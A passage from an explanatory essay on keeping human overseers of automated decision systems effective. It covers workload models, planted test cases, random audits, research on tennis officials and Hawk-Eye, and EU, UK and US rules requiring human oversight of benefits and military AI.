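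Neither fan-out formula measures how well the whole operation performs. Nehme and Cummings describe a later model that adds the cost of missed targets to the cost of running the drones, and is used to find a range of team sizes that is good enough. They also warn that formulas for identical vehicles don't apply directly to mixed ones, because an operator needs time to adjust when she switches between different tasks. An officer could probably supervise fewer systems if they covered housing, disability and childcare than if they were all copies of the same system.

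### Planted cases

Even a supervisor who has time may stop looking if she almost never finds anything. Airport screeners face this problem because nearly every bag is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in simulated luggage images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

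Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener sees more weapons than she otherwise would, and finds out straight away whether she caught or missed each planted one. She rarely gets this feedback from real bags, since nobody tells her about a weapon she let through. Her employer also gets a record of how many planted weapons she catches.

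A benefits agency could plant fictional claims on which the system's recommendation is wrong. In the earlier example with a 97% accurate system, the officer skips full checks because each prevents 1.8 units of harm but takes 2.4 units of effort. If the agency adds one planted error to her 60 claims, an average of 2.8 of the 61 recommendations are wrong, or 4.6%. If she minds missing a planted error as much as a real one, a check is worth about 2.8 units to her, which is more than the effort it takes, so she has a reason to resume checking.

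However, by the agency's own calculation, the effort of those checks still outweighs the real harm they prevent. Planting errors therefore makes most sense where officers give too little weight to the harm claimants suffer, or where the agency suspects the system is less accurate than it seems.

The planted cases also measure how well people check. If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. With one planted claim per officer each working day, getting that estimate would take five months for a single officer and two weeks for a team of ten.

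The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If every fictional claimant has the same style of payslip, officers will learn to recognise the test and may do no better on genuine claims. The agency must also make sure no planted decision reaches a real claimant or triggers a payment. It should tell officers promptly which errors it planted, or they may think the system is worse than it is and start overruling good advice.

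### Random audits

Planted cases show how well people catch errors, but not how many errors the system makes. To estimate that number, an agency has to investigate a random sample of real claims, including ones the system decided alone.

The officer who checks her 20 uncertain claims has time for one more check a day, which could be of a random claim from the 40 confident ones. If the error rate among those is 1% and a check finds 60% of errors, she would find an error about once in 167 working days, so her checks alone are nearly worthless. But if 50 officers each do one a day, the agency gets 250 audits a week and should find one or two errors. If a change in the housing rules raised the error rate to 5%, the agency would find seven or eight a week, and would know within a week or two that something had gone wrong.

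Planted cases help interpret these figures. If officers catch 60% of planted errors and find six real errors in 1,000 audits, the true number is probably closer to ten, provided real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones.

The audit sample has to be random, because officers who audit only suspicious-looking claims will overestimate the error rate and learn nothing about the mistakes that look normal. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a person never learns how often the system was right to leave a case alone. Random audits supply those missing outcomes. They also maintain some risk of detection for fraudsters, who might otherwise work out which kinds of claim nobody reads.

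When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Auditors can also be wrong, so an agency that counted every disagreement with them as a system error could mark some of the system's correct answers as errors. A second auditor could review the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system.

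### Giving up accuracy to keep people working

Planted errors make a system look less reliable so that people keep checking it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show when an organisation might benefit from going further and choosing a system that really is less reliable.

They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI system. The organisation gives the final say to either the AI or an employee. The employee then chooses how hard to work at finding a good option. The side with the final say picks its preferred option if it has found one, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal.

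A better AI gives the employee less reason to work, because her own findings are less likely to matter. In a simple version of the model, if the AI finds a good option with probability *E*, she finds one with probability 1 − *E* when the AI has the final say and 1 − *βE* when she does. Here *β* is the value to her of the AI's choice as a share of the value of her own favourite. She works harder when she has the final say because her findings then always count.

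Suppose the AI's choice is worth 100 to the organisation, the employee's favourite is worth 90, and *β* is 0.5. The model then gives these results:

| AI's success rate | Employee's success rate if the AI has the final say | Value to the organisation | Employee's success rate if she has the final say | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 100% | 90 |
| 30% | 70% | 74 | 85% | 81 |
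| 60% | 40% | 74 | 70% | 81 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 | 55% | 90 |

A mediocre AI is worse than none here, because the employee cuts her effort by more than the AI can make up for. Leaving her the final say reduces the loss from about 16 to 9. Putting the AI in charge becomes worthwhile only when it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may gain from an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends options the employee dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them. In a Stanford business school article on the research, Miller (2020) gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An unbiased AI might spur them to read every application, but the extra effort wouldn't help if they were reading to make a case for their favourites.

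The striking numbers in the table depend on the employee always succeeding without AI. If she succeeded only 60% of the time, the organisation would get 54 without AI, and an AI that succeeds 30% of the time and has the final say would raise that to about 56. The case for withholding the AI is therefore strongest where people are excellent without it and would put in much less effort with it.

Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the fact-checkers' effort by only about a tenth, and given the convex curve, Agarwal and colleagues would have gained nothing by making those probabilities vaguer. The main evidence on the other side comes from Dell'Acqua's recruiters, but their accuracy figures are in doubt. Planted errors in fictional cases can provide a similar incentive to stay attentive, without real errors that could cause a claimant to lose her home.

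### Umpires who can be overruled

Software can also check decisions after people make them. A benefits agency might let officers decide first and then have a system flag decisions that look wrong. This prevents officers from copying the system's answer, but they may take less care if they expect it to catch their mistakes, or change their decisions to avoid an embarrassing correction.

Professional tennis provides unusually good evidence. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge an official's call that a ball had landed in or out. When a player did, Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras, showed on a stadium screen where the ball had landed, and could overturn the call. Hawk-Eye had recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 matches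 where players could not challenge with those in 589 where they could.

Officials became more likely to call close balls in. Their error rate on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Their error rate on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in fell by 4.1 points.

The rules are a likely explanation. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the point is usually settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. A senior tennis official told Almog and colleagues that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Within matches, officials became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely after it overturned an "in" call.

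Officials did not appear to relax overall. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, they made slightly fewer mistakes with review, though the difference could be due to chance. But on serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the hardest calls, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and only seven of the 35 in the data lacked challenges. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. The changes within matches, however, make it more believable that officials were responding to corrections.

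The unadjusted figures for every 100 balls within 100 millimetres of the line are:

| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out |
|---|---|---|
| Original mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Original mistakes with review | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Mistakes left with review | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Players' challenges corrected only 28% of officials' mistakes, and the corrected calls were a skewed sample. Wrong "in" calls made up 61% of them, although officials made wrong "in" and "out" calls about equally often. An agency that judged its officers by successful appeals could be misled in the same way, which is another reason to audit unchallenged decisions.

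If officials had made the same initial mistakes as before, review would have left 10.2 errors per 100 close balls. It left 9.0 because they changed how they made calls. The organisers therefore gained more from the technology than a test on old matches would have predicted, as long as both kinds of error matter equally. If a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, they would have gained less than predicted, because officials had shifted towards the more harmful mistake.

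A benefits office may find a wrongful approval more awkward to correct than a wrongful refusal, because it may have to recover money that a family has already spent. Correcting a refusal may take only a back payment, though the claimant has gone without support in the meantime. Officers who expect a system to review their decisions might therefore refuse more doubtful claims. The agency would then see fewer embarrassing corrections, but more families would wait for money they were owed.

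## Laws and directives that require human oversight

Several laws require a person to take part in important decisions or to supervise the software, so an agency may not be free to decide which cases people examine. The effect of such a rule depends on how much attention that person can give. The benefits officer has 60 claims and time for 21 full checks, and under some of these rules she could sign the other 39 unread without anyone breaking the law.

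### Staying aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

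These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as decisions about benefits. For AI in products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Awareness of automation bias addresses only one cause of over-reliance. A warning might help an officer who wrongly believes that her system never fails. But an officer who skips checks because each takes 20 minutes may still accept the system's advice, even if she knows about the bias. Article 26 goes a little further by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time, but the Act sets no minimum.

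For remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people may still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image.

Some software that directs users' attention may fall outside the high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts certain systems that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. A developer might argue that a tool that indexes or summarises a claimant's file qualifies for this exemption, even though an omission from the summary could decide the claim.

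### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording that kept the word "solely".

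Because of that word, Article 22 does not protect the 39 claimants whose files the officer never opened if her signature counts as involvement. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than token, and the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The officer can hardly consider all the data in a 60-page file in one minute.

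In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the court looked at how lenders used the scores in practice. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also reasoned that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score.

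The ruling resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. But the case concerned two separate firms, so applying the ruling to an agency that runs its own system would extend it. The court also gave no figure for how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it.

A fixed quota of overrides could do harm, because officers with a very accurate system might be able to meet it only by rejecting good advice. What officers had time to read is better evidence of their involvement than how often they disagreed with the system.

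Britain has replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Parliament did not specify how much time or evidence makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement count, so they could set a standard without a new Act.

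The same Act allows more solely automated decisions than before. The strictest limits now apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Review on request saves reviewers' attention for disputed cases, but it doesn't help a claimant who doesn't realise that her claim was wrongly refused.

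British courts might also use older principles of administrative law. Kazim and Tomlinson suggested in 2023 that a decision may be open to challenge if the official followed a system's prompt and ignored other relevant considerations. Courts had not then applied these principles to automation bias. A claimant would also need evidence of what the official had read, such as a record of which documents she opened.

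### American civilian agencies

The White House budget office set the current rules for American civilian agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum leaves agencies to work out how much attention that oversight takes.

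The Department of Homeland Security revised a directive on AI in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but it no longer expressly requires it for AI used for significant or final agency decisions, as the January 2025 version did. Staff still may not rely solely on AI output to arrest someone, impose a civil penalty or deny a government benefit.

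A ban on sole reliance requires little attention from an officer, who could comply by glancing at the application form before accepting a recommended refusal. The revised directive also states that using AI for support work such as translation or transcription is not sole reliance. This is sensible for routine documents, but an officer who reads only a mistranslated interview may not find the error, however carefully she examines the text.

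The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never has to expire.

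### Weapons and the software that proposes targets

The American military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguity. The directive also requires a weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions, which could include a tired crew with a minute to decide.

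The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. This definition works well if operators study each target before selecting it, but an operator who takes only a few seconds to approve a target proposed by Maven may also count as having selected it. Targeting software that is not part of a weapon largely falls outside the directive.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the efforts in Congress but find important gaps in the protection of civilians.

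In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. Gallego warned that shorter testing or less room for human judgement could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The deadline fell in early September, but Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the rule in a report on a congressional hearing that month.

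The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls for states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn et al.). The declaration isn't legally binding, but nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

Training may help a person who misunderstands a system, as it may have helped the West Point cadets. But even a well-trained reviewer in Minab would have needed a recent image of the school. Draft wording from May 2025 by a UN expert group on autonomous weapons goes beyond training and includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. A military could detect this bias only by measuring how its staff respond to wrong advice.

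In September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Witnesses doubted that formal approval shows anyone is in control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

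Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wanted the Pentagon to check after strikes whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. He also pointed out that AI can help people verify intelligence and spot changes in images.

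The witnesses offered expert opinion and no new measurements, though their proposals would produce some measurements. The Pentagon may have trouble carrying out those proposals. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

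### Do oversight rules protect the wrong people?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued more broadly against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he reviewed, some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the software, and some demanded meaningful human involvement.

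Green argues that these policies depend on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which research suggests they can't do reliably. Adding a person can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt without making it safe. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

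For example, suppose the officer's agency buys a system that is wrong on 5% of claims and reassures the public that an officer approves every decision. Each day she has no time to check 39 of the claims, and the system will be wrong on about two of them. When a family loses its home because of one of these errors, the file will contain her signature but no record of the staffing decision that left her a minute to read it.

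One reply is that an agency can test oversight before relying on it. Green would agree, because he wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works and to submit their case for public approval before they adopt a system. The disagreement is about what to expect from the tests. Radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an accurate AI's predictions, but Allegheny's call workers caught many scores that were too low. Oversight can therefore work in some offices and fail in others, and an agency can't predict from a general rule whether its own will work.

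Defenders of oversight also point out that people may have information the system lacks. The commission opened its September hearing with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, where in 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

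A single story can't show how often people are right in such moments, but it does show why it matters where people are placed. Ellison could see the man's face, while someone who approves targets from a database sees only what the system displays, much like the officer who reads only a summary. This reply therefore supports putting people where they can learn something for themselves, but offers little support for adding a final sign-off.

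The third reply is that accountability has value apart from accuracy. A claimant may want a person to listen to her, give reasons and answer for the decision, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. Green's objection still applies if the official can't do those things. An officer who never opened the file has no reasons of her own to give, and the manager who set her workload, or the minister who approved the system, bears more responsibility than she does. Holding the officer accountable is worthwhile if she controls the decision, and otherwise the duty should fall on those who arranged her work.

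Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to rules that treat a person's presence as a safeguard in itself. It is weaker where an agency can show that its staff find errors, but showing this requires a more specific duty than any of these laws contains.

### What a testable duty would specify

A rule that an inspector could test would set a minimum time per case, give the overseer evidence from outside the system, require her to catch a certain share of planted errors, and protect her when she rejects a recommendation. Existing rules cover these points only in part:

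| Duty | Closest existing requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | The AI Act's "necessary support" for overseers | Any figure, or any mention of workload |
| Independent evidence | EU guidelines on considering all relevant data; two separate checks of biometric matches | A general duty to supply evidence from outside the system |
| Detection of planted errors | Testing before use, under the AI Act, M-25-21 and Directive 3000.09 | A set test of whether overseers catch wrong advice |
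| Power to reject without penalty | Authority to override, under the AI Act and the EU guidelines | Express protection from blame or extra work |

Existing law comes closest to requiring that officials have the power to reject automated advice. Polish counsellors had this power but hardly ever used it, and they had to justify every change in writing. An agency could remove some of the pressure to accept the advice by asking for a short reason whether the official accepts or rejects it, and by not counting overrides against her.

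Setting a minimum time would force agencies to be open about staffing. If every claim required 20 minutes, the officer's daily load would need nearly three officers. An agency that couldn't afford this might reserve the 20 minutes for proposed refusals and admit that software decides the rest. Claimants would at least know which decisions a person had examined. But time spent is weak evidence of careful review, since an officer can leave a file open while she does something else.

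Planted errors test whether an officer used the review time, but she could pass by rejecting everything. Suppose the system is wrong on 5 claims in 100 and officers correct 3 of those. If they also overturn more than 3 of the 95 correct recommendations, oversight causes more mistakes than it prevents. The test therefore has to include correct recommendations that look doubtful, and officers should take it with their normal workload. Mysyshyn similarly asked for military systems to be tested under realistic time pressure.

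EU aviation security rules already set time limits for airport screeners. A person screening cabin bags should not normally review a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes, and must then stop for at least 10. Under the same rules, screeners can train with projected threat images as one way to keep up their skills. Checking baggage X-rays is a much more uniform task than assessing benefits claims, so regulators would need to run trials to set different limits for different kinds of decision.
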